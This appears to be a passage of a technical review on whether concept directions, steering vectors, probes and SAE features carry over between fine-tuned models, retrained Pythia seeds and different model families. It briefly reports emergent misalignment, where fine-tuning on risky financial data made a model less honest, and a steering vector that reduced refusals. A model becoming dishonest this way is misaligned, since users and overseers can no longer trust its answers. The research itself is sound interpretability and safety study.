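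However, some directions work better than others. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2026) trained steering vectors that improved a model's mathematical reasoning, then trained new ones constrained to be perpendicular to the originals, and the new vectors performed worse. Trained vectors with a low cosine similarity may therefore still share an important direction, with a lot of irrelevant variation around it. A fairer comparison would measure the vectors' effects as well as the angles between them.

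### Fine-tuning runs that share a base model

Agreement is easier to obtain between fine-tuned models than between models trained from scratch. Fine-tuned copies start from the same weights, unlike separate pretraining runs, and if fine-tuning changes those weights only modestly, the copies' activations stay in roughly the same coordinates.

*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) gives an example involving emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly in unrelated situations. Fine-tuning Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial data lowered its score on an honesty test from 56.3% to 46.2%. Steering the fine-tuned model with an honesty vector from the original model raised the score to 79.4% with one method of applying the vector and 74.6% with another.

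The old honesty vector still works after fine-tuning, but many different vectors can have similar effects, so this result doesn't establish that a newly extracted direction would be the same. To support their conclusion that fine-tuning did not rotate the honesty direction, the researchers would need to compare the two directions directly, with a split-half test for each.

A shared base model doesn't guarantee that a vector will transfer. Sinii and colleagues moved their reasoning vectors between related versions of Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1, including base, instruction-trained and mathematics-specialised versions. They measured each result as a share of the improvement that the receiving model gained from its own vectors. Moving vectors from the base version of Qwen2.5-1.5B to the instruction-trained version produced 94% of that improvement. Moving them from the mathematics version of Qwen2.5-7B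 to the instruction-trained version made performance worse, with a score of −34%.

The internal changes behind emergent misalignment may also be less consistent than its effects on behaviour. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports only limited evidence for a stable internal signature of misalignment. Changes in the fine-tuned weights sometimes accompanied misalignment, but they were inconsistent across phases of training and didn't reliably coincide with changes in behaviour.

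## Fitting a rotation between nine retrained Pythia models

In *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, the independent researcher Jordan McCann trained a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on one Pythia model and applied it to eight retrained copies. The SAE reconstructed the copies' activations very badly, but it worked well after McCann rotated them. This is the most direct test so far of whether retrained language models share a geometry up to a rotation. The rotation recovers some shared structure, but the main score could be high even if many individual concepts did not match across models.

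### The procedure

McCann used nine of the PolyPythias, each with 70 million weights, six layers and a 512-dimensional residual stream. The text was 256 passages of 256 tokens each, about 65,500 in total. McCann recorded activations before the first layer and after every layer, and used SAEs with 4,096 features.

Let A₁ hold the first run's activations at one of these seven points, and let A hold another run's activations for the same tokens, with every column centred to mean zero. The test has three steps:

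1. Find the Procrustes rotation Q that minimises ‖AQ − A₁‖. If the singular value decomposition of AᵀA₁ is USVᵀ, the answer is Q = UVᵀ.
2. Put the rotated activations through the SAE trained on the first run.
3. Compute the explained variance, 1 − Σ‖h − ĥ‖² / Σ‖h − h̄‖², where h is an activation given to the SAE, ĥ is the SAE's reconstruction and h̄ is the mean activation.

Perfect reconstruction scores 1, always guessing the mean scores 0, and anything worse scores below 0. The table shows the main results for Pythia and for some much smaller networks trained to match brackets. The ranges show how the results varied, mainly between points in the residual stream.

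| Measure | Bracket networks | Pythia-70m |
|---|---|---|
| Explained variance, unrotated | Below 0 everywhere after the input | −2.11 to 0.75 |
| Explained variance, rotated | 0.976 to 0.990 | 0.85 to 0.99 |
| Correlation of feature strengths, unrotated | 0.03 to 0.51 | 0.01 to 0.08 |
| Correlation of feature strengths, rotated | 0.27 to 0.74 | 0.25 to 0.44 |

The negative scores are not evidence that the runs represent different things, because the SAE would also fail on a rotated copy of the first model, which would have exactly the same geometry. Part of the failure may also come from a difference in the runs' average activations rather than from rotation. An SAE adds a constant vector to every reconstruction, and it learns that vector from the average activation of the run it was trained on. If another run's average is different, every reconstruction is off by roughly the same amount.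 A control that only moved the second run's average onto the first's would show how much of the improvement came from the rotation.

### The bracket-matching networks

The smaller networks are transformers with two layers, a 64-dimensional residual stream and 104,448 weights. They read strings of three kinds of brackets. At each position they output the current bracket, the number of brackets still open (up to eight) and whether the string has broken the rules so far. McCann chose this task because researchers can examine a network this small weight by weight.

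McCann trained one network normally, then trained four more with the first network's input and output weights copied in and frozen. The residual stream before the first layer is therefore identical in all five. The first network's SAE worked equally well on all of them at that point, which confirms that the test works when there is nothing to correct. Another five networks shared no weights. Their scores were between −1.53 and −0.58 without rotation and between 0.965 and 0.987 with it, so the recovery doesn't depend on the frozen weights.

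These networks also show that two runs can match well after rotation and still work differently. McCann searched for a combination of reorderings, rescalings and rotations that would make the networks' weights agree, and found none that came close. After the best alignment, McCann removed each of ten components in turn. The effects correlated at only 0.52 to 0.69 between networks, although the networks' outputs were almost the same.

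Fehlauer and colleagues found that the predictions of small Pythia models differ considerably between seeds. McCann's description of independently trained transformers as computing the same function is therefore less true of these models than of the bracket networks, where it is nearly true. The theoretical reasons for expecting a rotation are strongest for models with identical predictions, so they apply only loosely here.

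### Is the rotation random?

McCann also claims that the fitted rotations look like uniformly random ones, as if someone had chosen each run's orientation blindly from all those possible. One test measures how far Q is from the identity matrix I, which leaves everything in place:

‖Q − I‖² = 2d − 2·trace(Q)

The trace of a random rotation in many dimensions averages 0, with a standard deviation of 1. For d = 512, the distance should therefore be 32.00, give or take 0.03. The distances for the 56 fitted rotations (eight pairs of runs at seven points) averaged 31.99, and the middle 80% lay between 31.94 and 32.03.

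A second test compared the eigenvalues of Q, which lie on the unit circle, with those of simulated random rotations. A random rotation's eigenvalues are spread almost evenly around the circle, and McCann found no detectable difference between the fitted rotations and the simulated ones.

A rotation can pass both tests without being random. If Q simply moved each axis to the position of the next one, and the last axis to the position of the first, its distance from the identity would be exactly 32 and its eigenvalues would be perfectly evenly spaced. McCann ruled out this kind of explanation with a third test, in which the nearest reordering of the axes was still 29.6 away from Q. For a truly random rotation, that distance should be at least 29.8, so the runs may have a faint preference for the same axes, like the one De Varda and colleagues found at 160M. The gap could also have another cause,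 such as a matching procedure that allowed axes to be flipped.

A rotation can look random and still fit poorly. If A and A₁ held unrelated noise, the best rotation between them would look random too. The tests show that the runs have unrelated orientations, as one would expect from starting weights that favour no direction, but not how much of the difference between the runs is due to orientation.

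McCann also claims that the best map between runs is orthogonal (a rotation or reflection), not merely affine (a general linear map plus a constant shift). McCann contrasts this with *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025), which fits affine maps between different language models. But the Procrustes method can only return an orthogonal matrix, and McCann fitted no other kind of map to the activations, so the experiment doesn't show whether a general linear map would have done better.

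McCann also compared two checkpoints of the first run, from steps 3,000 and 143,000, at layer 3. The explained variance was −0.86 without a rotation and 0.73 with one. The rotation was at a distance of 16.81 from the identity, which implies that a typical direction keeps a cosine of about 0.72 with its original position. So the orientation was partly set by step 3,000 but changed a good deal afterward. The explained variance with a rotation is lower than any of the averages for pairs of finished runs, perhaps because later training changes the geometry in ways that a rotation can't undo. McCann describes this comparison, which uses a single pair of checkpoints, as the most doubtful part of the work.

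### What a high explained variance can hide

A few directions often account for most of the variance in a language model's activations, and an SAE can score well by reconstructing those and little else. Delisle and Tan give a formula for the simplest case. If a share w of the variance lies along the single strongest direction, then

total unexplained share = w · (share unexplained along it) + (1 − w) · (share unexplained elsewhere)

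SAEs usually reconstruct the strongest direction almost perfectly, so the first term is close to zero and the error in the other directions is about 1/(1 − w) times the reported error. In one extreme case, Delisle and Tan's SAEs explained 99.96% of the variance in Qwen-2.5-7B but left 33% of the variance outside the strongest direction unexplained.

Their results imply that w is between 78% and 93% in the middle of a 70M Pythia model. An explained variance of 0.95 would leave between 23% and 71% of the variance outside the strongest direction unexplained. An SAE that captured only the strongest direction would score between 0.78 and 0.93, which overlaps the lower part of McCann's range for rotated activations. A score of 0.99 is much more reassuring, since it would leave only about 5% to 14% of the variance outside that direction unexplained. In Pythia-1.4B, w was 93% to 94% at two earlier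 layers and 11% at the last, so this problem could be severe at some of McCann's seven points and minor at others.

A deeper problem would remain even if all directions had equal variance. Explained variance compares a rotated activation with its own reconstruction, not with the first run's activation for the same token.

In the toy model of man, woman, king and queen, suppose an SAE has two features, (1, 0) for royalty and (0, 1) for gender, and the alignment map wrongly swaps the two axes. Woman moves from (0, 1) to (1, 0), king from (2, 0) to (0, 2), and queen from (2, 1) to (1, 2). The SAE can still reconstruct all four words exactly, so the explained variance is 1, but the royalty feature now fires for woman and the gender feature fires for king.

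A Procrustes fit wouldn't make this mistake, because it uses matching tokens, and swapping woman and king would increase its error. But it gives most weight to high-variance directions and could easily mix up low-variance ones. The SAE might still reconstruct the result well.

As one baseline, McCann generated Gaussian noise with the same mean and covariance as the bracket networks' activations, so it had the right amount of variation in every direction but no connection to any string of brackets. The SAE's explained variance on this noise was between 0.94 and 0.98. McCann uses the result to emphasise how badly unrotated transfer fails, but it also weakens the case for the rotated transfer, because much of the improvement could come from giving the activations the right spread, whether or not the individual features match.

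The rotated activations did a little better than the noise, leaving about 1% to 2.4% of the variance unexplained, compared with 2% to 6% for the noise. It would help to see the same baseline for Pythia, along with a rotation that matches the two runs' directions in order of variance and ignores which token is which. If that rotation also scored 0.85 to 0.99, the score would be almost no evidence of shared concepts.

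### Comparing the features one at a time

McCann also compared the runs token by token, correlating each SAE feature's strength on the first run's activations with its strength on another run's activations for the same text. In Pythia, rotation raised the average correlation from between 0.01 and 0.08 to between 0.25 and 0.44. The share of features with a correlation above 0.5 rose from at most 8% to between 15% and 51%, depending on the layer. The average was lowest after the final layer.

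This is better evidence for a shared geometry than the explained variance is. Fitting a rotation always produces some agreement by chance, but with this much text that agreement should be small. If McCann fitted the rotation to all 65,500 tokens and the two runs' activations were unrelated noise with equal variance in every direction, matched coordinates would correlate at only about 0.08 on average.

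The correlations are still modest. A feature with a correlation of 0.44 shares only 19% of its variance between the two runs. McCann concludes that rotation accounts for all but a small part of the difference between runs, which is a generous reading of these numbers.

The true agreement may be higher, for two reasons. A feature fires only when an activation passes a threshold, so a small error in the alignment can switch it on or off. The SAEs also had very little training data. Ghosh and colleagues used about 76 times as much and still found that hardly any features matched those of a fully trained SAE. Some of McCann's features may therefore reflect accidents of a small sample, and we shouldn't expect those features to reappear in another run.

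There could also be an opposite effect, because features that depend partly on the strongest directions would correlate across runs even if the concepts they were meant to represent didn't match. It's hard to say which effect is larger without a breakdown by feature.

### A decoder match that is too good

The strangest result is that the SAE dictionaries at Pythia's intermediate layers matched closely across runs without any rotation. McCann trained a separate SAE on each run and compared their decoder columns, which are the directions that features add to the reconstruction. At these layers, the average cosine between a column and its best match in another run's SAE was 0.91 to 0.93, and at least 99% of the columns had a match above 0.5.

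That shouldn't happen if the runs' orientations are unrelated. A random rotation sends each direction to a random one, and in 512 dimensions the closest of 4,096 random directions to a given direction has a cosine with it of only about 0.16 on average. Liu's *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning* derives this kind of baseline from the statistics of random vectors and reports that it is accurate to within 0.03% for 128 to 1,024 dimensions.

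McCann's explanation is that the decoder columns align while the encoder, which determines which SAE features fire, reads from a rotated frame. This explanation can't be complete, because the decoder has to reconstruct activations in the coordinates of the run it was trained on. If one run's activations must be rotated to fit another run's dictionary, the useful decoder columns should need the same rotation.

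The match is also suspiciously high compared with the agreement between SAEs trained on a single model, where no rotation is involved. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) retrained SAEs on one fixed copy of Pythia-160M and measured agreement between their dictionaries in two ways. ReLU SAEs scored 0.90 and 0.82, and TopK SAEs scored 0.84 and 0.78. The models and settings differ from McCann's, but it would be odd for SAEs trained on different models to agree more closely than SAEs trained on the same one.

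A likely explanation is that all of McCann's SAEs started from the same random weights and didn't move far from them. Suppose each decoder column drifted about 16 degrees during training, leaving it with a cosine of 0.96 to its starting direction, and the drifts in different SAEs were unrelated. Corresponding columns in two SAEs would then have a cosine of about 0.96², or 0.92, which is what McCann found. Features that never fired might not have moved at all, in which case they would match perfectly.

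This remains a hypothesis, because neither the paper nor McCann's post about it on the forum LessWrong, *Features of SAEs are universal*, specifies the SAEs' starting weights. McCann's released code could settle the matter, as could a simple experiment that gives each SAE a different random start. If the hypothesis is right, the match in that experiment should fall to near 0.16 before rotation. Rotating the decoder columns should then raise it, to the extent that the runs share features.

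Two other studies make it more plausible that McCann's decoders had hardly moved. *Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders* reports that, with limited computing power and a fixed store of activations, reconstruction can appear to have converged while the match between decoders trained from different seeds is still within 1.5% of chance. In a small transformer trained on modular arithmetic, Liu found that reconstruction levelled off within 20 passes through the data, but the decoder match kept rising for over 1,000 passes and ended at 0.73. Liu also found a high match that was an artefact of resetting inactive features. It reached 0.888 after ten passes but soon fell below the level reached without resetting.

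If the starting weights explain the decoder match, the rotation results in the table are not directly affected, since each uses a single SAE. But McCann's puzzle of matching decoders and mismatched encoders would disappear. Much of McCann's criticism of earlier work on SAE universality would also no longer hold, because it depends on a decoder match of this size being normal between independently trained models.

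### Steering vectors without the rotation

McCann also tested whether steering vectors carry over between runs. For Pythia, McCann computed differences of means at layer 3 of the first run, using 20 sentences on each side, for three concepts: positive and negative sentiment, a preference between names in a sentence, and large and small numbers. McCann added each vector, unchanged, to the other runs and used KL divergence to measure how much their predictions changed.

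The vectors moved the other runs' predictions 1.8 to 10 times as far as they moved the first run's. McCann calls this "inverted" transfer, which suggests that the vectors steered the other runs in the opposite direction. The paper refers once to an inverted sign, and *Features of SAEs are universal* says that such directions steer the opposite way. The Pythia results don't show this, because they are measured by KL divergence, which is never negative and so can reveal a larger effect but not an opposite one. A sentiment vector that made the text more negative and one that made it incoherent could have the same KL divergence.

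The evidence from the bracket networks is no clearer. One vector had no effect on the first network at the lowest strength tested and reduced the other networks' accuracy by 0.183. This isn't a reversal, because there was no effect in the first network to reverse. Another vector, which changed the number of open brackets, worked almost equally well in every network with the same frozen output weights, as expected, because those weights determine which direction the network reads the number from.

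If the runs' orientations are random, an unrotated steering vector is an arbitrary direction in the new run. It should have no consistent effect on the intended concept, though it could easily disrupt the model. McCann would need to compare it with random vectors of the same length to find out whether it had any more specific effect.

McCann reports no test of rotating the steering vectors first, which is the obvious next step. The paper's abstract says that the fitted rotation transfers steering vectors between models, but the paper only gives steering results for unrotated vectors. In the LessWrong post, McCann lists improved steering after rotation among the predictions that could prove the account wrong. The prediction is reasonable, since *Atlas-Alignment* (2025) rotated steering vectors from one language model to another and found that they came within 5.6 points, on average, of vectors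 computed in the receiving model. But that result doesn't show whether rotation would work between retrained copies of one model.

### A decisive version of the experiment

A better experiment would start with concepts instead of SAE features, and would keep the text used to fit the alignment map separate from the examples used to find each concept's direction. The PolyPythias are well suited to this because they include ten runs at each size, so researchers could estimate how much the result varies between pairs of runs. They could also use the extra 160M runs to test whether models with the same starting weights need a smaller rotation.

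Researchers would fit both a rotation and a general linear map between two runs on ordinary text, then test which one brings the first run's directions for concepts such as plurality, gender, tense and sentiment closer to the second run's. Split-half agreement within each run would show how high a cosine to expect.

The general linear map has about twice as many adjustable numbers as the rotation and will always fit the original text at least as well, so only its performance on the held-out concepts matters. If it maps their directions no better than the rotation does, there is little reason to think that the runs stretch the space differently. The researchers should also use differences of means throughout, because a general linear map transforms probe weights by a different rule than it does differences of means.

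A second test uses parallel offsets and needs no alignment map. Within each run, researchers could measure the cosine between pairs of offsets, such as king to queen and man to woman, for many word pairs. They could also measure the angles between different concepts, such as gender and plurality. If the runs differ only in orientation, these values should agree across runs, apart from noise. If the same offsets are parallel in every run but the angles between concepts vary, the runs share a geometry only up to a general linear map. If offsets that are parallel in one run aren't parallel in another, no linear map can match the two runs' concepts exactly.

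The last test is steering, and it could follow Murphy and Brostow, who fit a rotation on one set of words and then use it to steer a second model towards words they left out. No held-out word shares a stem with a word used in the fit, so "walking" couldn't help to place "walked". They score each attempt by the change in the odds of the intended output, which would show whether a vector with a large effect was working backwards. For retrained Pythia models, researchers would compare the rotated vector with the receiving run's own vector, the unrotated vector and random vectors of the same length. They could repeat the test with the general linear map to see whether any advantage in matching directions also leads to better control of the model.

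## Concept directions carried between different model families

Some of the most direct evidence on shared concept directions comes from comparing models from different organisations, which have different architectures, tokenisers and training data. If models as different as Llama and Qwen share a concept geometry, two runs that differ only in their seed plausibly share it too. Experiments across families show considerable agreement in how words relate to one another. Probes tend to transfer better than steering vectors, and some concepts transfer much better than others.

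No theorem shows that agreement between families implies agreement between seeds, but two results from small models support the inference. Pythia runs with different seeds were more alike than models from different laboratories, both in De Varda and colleagues' matching of units and in the attention comparison in *Emergent Structure in the Marginal Attention Space of Language Models*. However, developers choose which runs to release, so published models provide little evidence about runs that go wrong, such as the two outliers among the PolyPythias. A mismatch between Llama and Qwen also wouldn't show that reruns of Llama differ from one another, because it could come from the two models' designs or data.

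### A direction for every word

A concept direction usually depends on the examples that researchers choose. Murphy and Brostow avoid this choice by deriving a direction for each word from the way a model computes its output. Let h be an activation at some layer, let z be the final-layer state, and let u(t) be the model's output vector for word t. The Jacobian J is a table of how much each coordinate of z changes when each coordinate of h changes slightly. Adding a small vector δ to h changes z by about Jδ, which changes the word's score by

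u(t)·Jδ = (Jᵀu(t))·δ

The direction that raises the score fastest is therefore

v(t) = Jᵀu(t)

For example, if the later layers doubled the first coordinate and left the second unchanged, a word with u = (1, 1) would have v = (2, 1), because a change along the first coordinate would have twice the effect. Murphy and Brostow average J over short Wikipedia passages and include effects on both the current and later positions in the text.

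They computed these vectors for 23 language models from five families (Pythia, Qwen3, OLMo-2, Llama 3 and Gemma 3). For each model, they took the vectors for 1,456 words, subtracted the average vector, and calculated the cosine between every pair. They then compared the models' tables of cosines using a version of CKA that gives unrelated models an average score of zero. Across 207 pairs of models from different families, the average score rose from 0.50 at the first layer to 0.78 in late layers. The average score was 0.002 when they shuffled the words.

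The output vectors account for much of this agreement. Comparing the vectors u(t) alone gave 0.64, and passing them back through layers with random weights gave 0.57. When Murphy and Brostow used regression to remove the similarities already present in each model's output vectors, the remaining agreement rose with depth from 0.40 to 0.54. The intermediate layers therefore share some structure that the output vectors don't explain, though less than one might infer from a score of 0.78. The 207 pairs come from only ten combinations of families, so they amount to far fewer than 207 independent tests.

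Agreement increased with model size up to about a billion weights and then levelled off. All the PolyPythias are smaller than that, so reruns of larger models may agree more closely than the PolyPythias seeds do.

### How much a rotation carries over

Murphy and Brostow next tested whether one model's word vectors could steer another. For 56 ordered pairs of models from different families, they fitted a rotation on 6,000 words and used it to carry over the vectors of 300 other words. They also fitted a general linear map, with a penalty on large weights.

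They mainly measured the side effects of steering. For example, steering a model towards "dog" should raise the probability of "puppy" more than that of "carburetor". For each held-out word, they steered the receiving model once with the carried vector and once with the model's own vector for that word, then correlated the two sets of probability changes across about 2,500 other words.

| Map between the models | Middle layer | Late layer |
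|---|---|---|
| General linear map | 0.85 | 0.78 |
| Rotation after adjusting each model's variances | 0.84 | 0.77 |
| Rotation | 0.78 | 0.72 |
| Rotation fitted on shuffled word pairs | 0 or below | 0 or below |

The rotation's correlations are about 92% as high as the general linear map's, though this ratio doesn't measure relative steering strength. In the middle layer, steering made the intended word the most likely candidate slightly more often with the rotation (95.5%) than with the linear map (91.7%).

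Murphy and Brostow attribute the linear map's advantage to stretching, because a rotation did almost as well once they had adjusted for how much each model's vectors vary in each direction. This adjustment uses no information about how words in one model correspond to words in the other. But stretching still changes the angles between concepts, so on the scale used to compare seeds, the families match closely after a rotation and somewhat more closely after a linear map.

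The correlations in the table also overstate how similar the models are, because both vectors in each comparison steer the same receiving model. When Murphy and Brostow steered each model with its own vectors and compared the side effects between models, the correlation was only 0.44 to 0.45. A rotation can thus point a vector in roughly the right direction even when the two models respond quite differently to steering.

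These results are stronger evidence about concepts than the explained variance that McCann reported for rotated Pythia activations, because the tested words were not used to fit the rotation. But they are averages over hundreds of single words, so they don't show how well a relation such as singular to plural matches between families.

### How context moves concepts

A word's activation depends on its context, so a shared geometry should also include similar movements when the context changes. Hu, Niu and Varma (2026), in *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry*, tested this on 23 models from six families. They placed about 1,000 words in a neutral prompt ("Thinking of the following concept") and in five others that asked about the word's category, sensory properties, typical situations, associated feelings or general world knowledge. If r(w, c) is the activation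 of word w in prompt c, the displacement is

φ(w, c) = r(w, c) − r(w, neutral)

The displacements varied in direction, and the single direction that best summarised them accounted for only 7% to 15% of their variance. Displacements of concrete words were more alike in direction, and words with many close neighbours in meaning moved less.

To test whether this pattern carries over between families, Hu and colleagues predicted how words move in one model from relations in another. They set aside a fifth of the words and calculated s(w, j), the cosine in the source model between the displacement of a held-out word w and that of each remaining word j. The predicted displacement in the receiving model is

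φ′(w) = Σ s(w, j)·φ′(j) / Σ |s(w, j)|

where φ′(j) is the displacement of word j in the receiving model. Suppose the held-out word is "queen", and its displacement in the source model has a cosine of 0.6 with that of "king" and 0.4 with that of "woman". With only those two words to draw on, the prediction would be 0.6 times the displacement of "king" in the receiving model plus 0.4 times that of "woman". No map between the spaces is involved, so differences in orientation can't affect the result.

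Predictions from Qwen2.5-7B to Llama 3.1, Ministral 3 and Gemma 2 were better than predictions with shuffled weights or random vectors, for how far each word moved and for the direction in which it departed from the average movement. The shuffled and random predictions were almost unrelated to the true displacements.

Hu and colleagues also guarded against chance agreement in their similarity scores. They permuted the word labels 200 times, set a threshold γ near the top of the resulting scores, and rescaled the observed score:

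calibrated score = max(0, observed − γ) / (maximum possible − γ)

Permuting the labels is a useful control but a fairly easy one to pass, because any property that affects a word similarly in both models, such as being long enough to split into several tokens, would also produce agreement that disappears under permutation. Randomly reassigning words to prompts is a more demanding control because it keeps the same words and positions. Agreement between models on how words relate to one another was much lower under this control than with the real prompts, so the identity of the words alone doesn't explain the agreement.

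More capable models seem to agree more. Hu and colleagues compared the displacements in 16 models with those in Qwen2.5-32B. Agreement, measured by CKA, correlated at 0.78 with the models' scores on a general knowledge test and at 0.31 with their size. But five of the 16 were smaller Qwen2.5 models, so shared training may explain part of the pattern.

### Carrying probes to another family

A more practical test is whether a probe trained on one model detects the same concept in a second model. Researchers usually measure this with AUROC, the probability that the probe scores a random example with the concept higher than a random example without it. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

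Lee and Kondor trained eleven linear probes on Qwen-2.5-7B, including ones for toxicity, sentiment and jailbreaking (attempts to bypass a model's safety training). They kept only the directions that affected at least one probe's score. They then ran the same unlabelled texts through a second model and used regression to align the two models along those directions. They used the second model's labels only to evaluate the result.

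| Concept | On Qwen-2.5-7B itself | Carried to Qwen-2.5-3B | Carried to Mistral-7B | Control with random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.51 |
| Toxicity | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.58 |
| Moderation | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.51 |
| Harmful content | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.63 |
| Jailbreaking | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.67 | 0.52 |

The sentiment probe transferred to Mistral almost perfectly, while the jailbreaking probe lost most of its accuracy above chance. The control suggests that the regression could not have produced most of these results from the texts alone, though the margin is smaller for harmful content. For toxicity and sentiment, the transferred probes did at least as well as new probes trained on 500 labelled examples from the receiving model.

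The two families may represent jailbreaking differently, or the alignment between them may be inaccurate. Lee and Kondor found that probes carried between models improved as they added unlabelled text for the alignment. Mistral-7B's activations have 4,096 dimensions, so a small sample of text is too little to fit a regression on them reliably. Low accuracy in the second model is therefore weaker evidence of different geometry than high accuracy is of shared geometry.

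Lee and Kondor also ran an experiment with fewer probes, deliberately leaving some concepts out of the set. A regression between the models' whole activation spaces still transferred a probe for privacy violations to Mistral with an AUROC of 0.93. When they limited the alignment to the directions of the other probes, the AUROC fell to 0.68. They regard the lower figure as a useful warning that the alignment doesn't cover the concept. The higher figure is more relevant to shared geometry because it suggests that a general linear map preserves directions that nobody selected when fitting it.

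### Steering vectors are harder to carry

The earliest of these transfer experiments used models from one family. Bello, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis*, proposed that a linear map plus a constant connects models that share a tokeniser and training data. They fitted such a map from Gemma-2-2B to Gemma-2-9B and used it to carry steering vectors. A vector that reduced refusals in the smaller model had about the same effect in the larger one as a vector found there directly. The effects of carried and native vectors were also highly correlated on most tasks in a set of multiple-choice tests.

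The paper's second piece of evidence is less convincing than the steering results. Bello and colleagues fitted a linear map between the feature dictionaries of two sparse autoencoders, one for each model, and reported a low error of about 114. The target dictionary has 16,384 features. If each feature vector has length 1, as is usual, the whole dictionary has a norm of 128, so an error of 114 means that the map explained only about 21% of it. Regression on 3,584 unrelated columns, the number in the other dictionary, would explain about 22% by chance. The random matrices used for comparison had much larger errors, but possibly only because their entries were larger. The fit also pairs features by their position in each dictionary, which is arbitrary, so a poor result would not be surprising.

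Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, compared probes and steering vectors across Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B. They first showed that the two uses favour different directions within each model. They studied the family

w = (Σ + λI)⁻¹Δμ

where Δμ is the difference of means and Σ describes how activations vary within each group. With a large λ, w points along the difference of means. With a smaller λ, it turns away from directions in which examples of the same group differ a lot, which makes it a better classifier.

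The best probe had a smaller λ than the best steering vector for both truthfulness and sentiment in all three models. For truthfulness, the best probe changed the models' answers only 21% to 64% as much as the difference of means did. Sadeghi and Becker made this comparison at strengths that disturbed predictions on unrelated text equally, so the larger effect could not be due to greater disruption of the model.

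A linear map from model A to model B carries a difference of means directly, but a probe needs the map's inverse, which doesn't exist if the models have different numbers of dimensions. Sadeghi and Becker therefore used a separate map for probes, from model B's activations back to model A's: h_A ≈ N·h_B + c. Substituting this into the probe's score gives

w·h_A ≈ (Nᵀw)·h_B + constant

so the carried probe is Nᵀw.

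Sadeghi and Becker fitted both maps on Wikipedia text unrelated to either concept. They tested the two concepts on six ordered pairs of models, giving twelve cases. Probes carried to another model kept 81% to 91% of the above-chance AUROC of that model's own probe. Carried differences of means kept 44% to 93% of the steering effect of the receiving model's own vector, a smaller share than the probe kept in 11 of the 12 cases. However, nine cases were inconclusive by the criteria they set in advance.

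AUROC exaggerates the difference because it changes slowly near its maximum. If both groups' scores follow bell curves of equal width, a probe with an AUROC of 0.97 can lose 30% of the separation between the groups and still score about 0.91. Carried probes kept 65% to 79% of the separation, which in nine of the twelve cases was more than the share of the steering effect that was kept. The maps also fitted texts about truthfulness and sentiment less well than neutral text, which may explain some of the lost steering effect. A better map might narrow the gap, so it is unclear from this experiment whether the families are more alike in how a concept can be detected than in how it affects their output.

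### Where families seem to disagree

The most striking disagreement comes from *Detecting and Steering LLMs' Empathy in Action* (Cadile, 2025), which used differences of means to find an empathy direction in each of Phi-3-mini, Qwen2.5-7B and Dolphin, a version of Llama 3.1 without safety training. At its best layer, each direction separated empathic from task-focused texts almost perfectly. On 12 new texts written by Phi-3, Phi-3's probe scores correlated at 0.71 with human ratings of empathy. The corresponding correlations were −0.06 for Qwen and 0.18 for Dolphin.

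The three models' activations have 3,072, 3,584 and 4,096 dimensions, so a probe from one can't be applied to another. Each probe must have scored the texts using its own model's activations. The scores therefore can't disagree for the reason Cadile gives, which is that the models encode empathy in different coordinates that researchers would have to align first.

The correlations could be weak because the directions represent different things. One direction might depend more on warmth of tone, for example, and another on willingness to abandon a task. Chance could also plausibly explain them, because there were only 12 texts. The 95% confidence intervals run from about −0.61 to 0.53 for Qwen and from −0.44 to 0.68 for Dolphin, so the true correlation could be fairly strong. All three probes classified the 30 held-out test texts almost perfectly, so they must largely agree on clear examples.

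Specht, Krey and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Linear Concepts*, looked for concepts that don't form single directions. They compressed each layer's activations with a nonlinear method, grouped nearby tokens into clusters, and treated each cluster as a concept. To compare two models, they calculated s(i, j), how similarly one model assigns tokens i and j to clusters, and s′(i, j), the same quantity for the other model. The alignment score is

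1 − average over pairs of |s(i, j) − s′(i, j)|

Similarity scores between Qwen3 models of different sizes were high at corresponding depths. Scores between Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B were much lower, and layers at similar depths tended only faintly to match. Model families may share broad linear relations but group individual tokens differently, which CKA could miss.

However, this is a single cross-family comparison, based on 1,024 matched texts. Llama and Qwen split words into different tokens, so Specht and colleagues had to average cluster assignments over tokens to match them, which may have lowered the score. In a typical layer, their method also left more than half of the tokens unclustered, and the formula treats two such tokens as perfectly alike. The score therefore depends partly on which tokens each model's clustering leaves out. Clustering the same model's activations again with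 a new seed would show how much of the gap between families is noise.

### Does shared text explain the agreement?

Language models from different families learn from text that probably overlaps. Their concept geometries may therefore match because of this shared text, not because language or the world favours one geometry. The overlap hardly matters when comparing seeds, since two reruns share all their text, but it affects whether we should expect the same geometry in a model trained on other text.

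By themselves, shared word counts explain little of the agreement between model families. Murphy and Brostow used regression to remove whatever PMI values and GloVe embeddings could predict, and the CKA between families in late layers fell only from 0.78 to 0.72. Hu and colleagues similarly found that language models agreed more with one another than with word2vec or GloVe. Neither test rules out that the models learned the same longer patterns from the same documents.

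Image classifiers provide a stronger test because they never see text, so shared training documents can't explain a successful transfer. Murphy and Brostow used 19 networks trained only to assign photographs to 1,000 numbered classes. They used the names of some classes to fit a rotation from each language model to each classifier, then applied it to the word vectors for 120 other classes. The rotated vectors raised the odds of the intended class about twentyfold relative to the other classes, and the average effect was positive for all 437 pairs of models.

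However, the carried vectors had only 23% of the effect of the classifiers' own vectors, measured by the change in log-odds. About two thirds of the increase also applied to closely related classes, so most of what carried over was a broad category rather than the exact class. The classifiers also learned human categories, though not from text, because people chose the classes and labelled the photographs.

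Specht and colleagues clustered activations from English and Mandarin text together, then measured how much more cluster membership a sentence shared with its translation than with a random sentence. The average difference was 0.001 for GPT-2, 0.024 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.039 to 0.049 for the Qwen3 models. They conclude that training determines whether a model shares concepts between languages, and they treat this as evidence against a universal geometry. But GPT-2 learned mainly from English, so it may not understand the Mandarin sentences. Training a separate model on each language would be a better test, because each model would be competent in its own language and the two would have few training documents in common.
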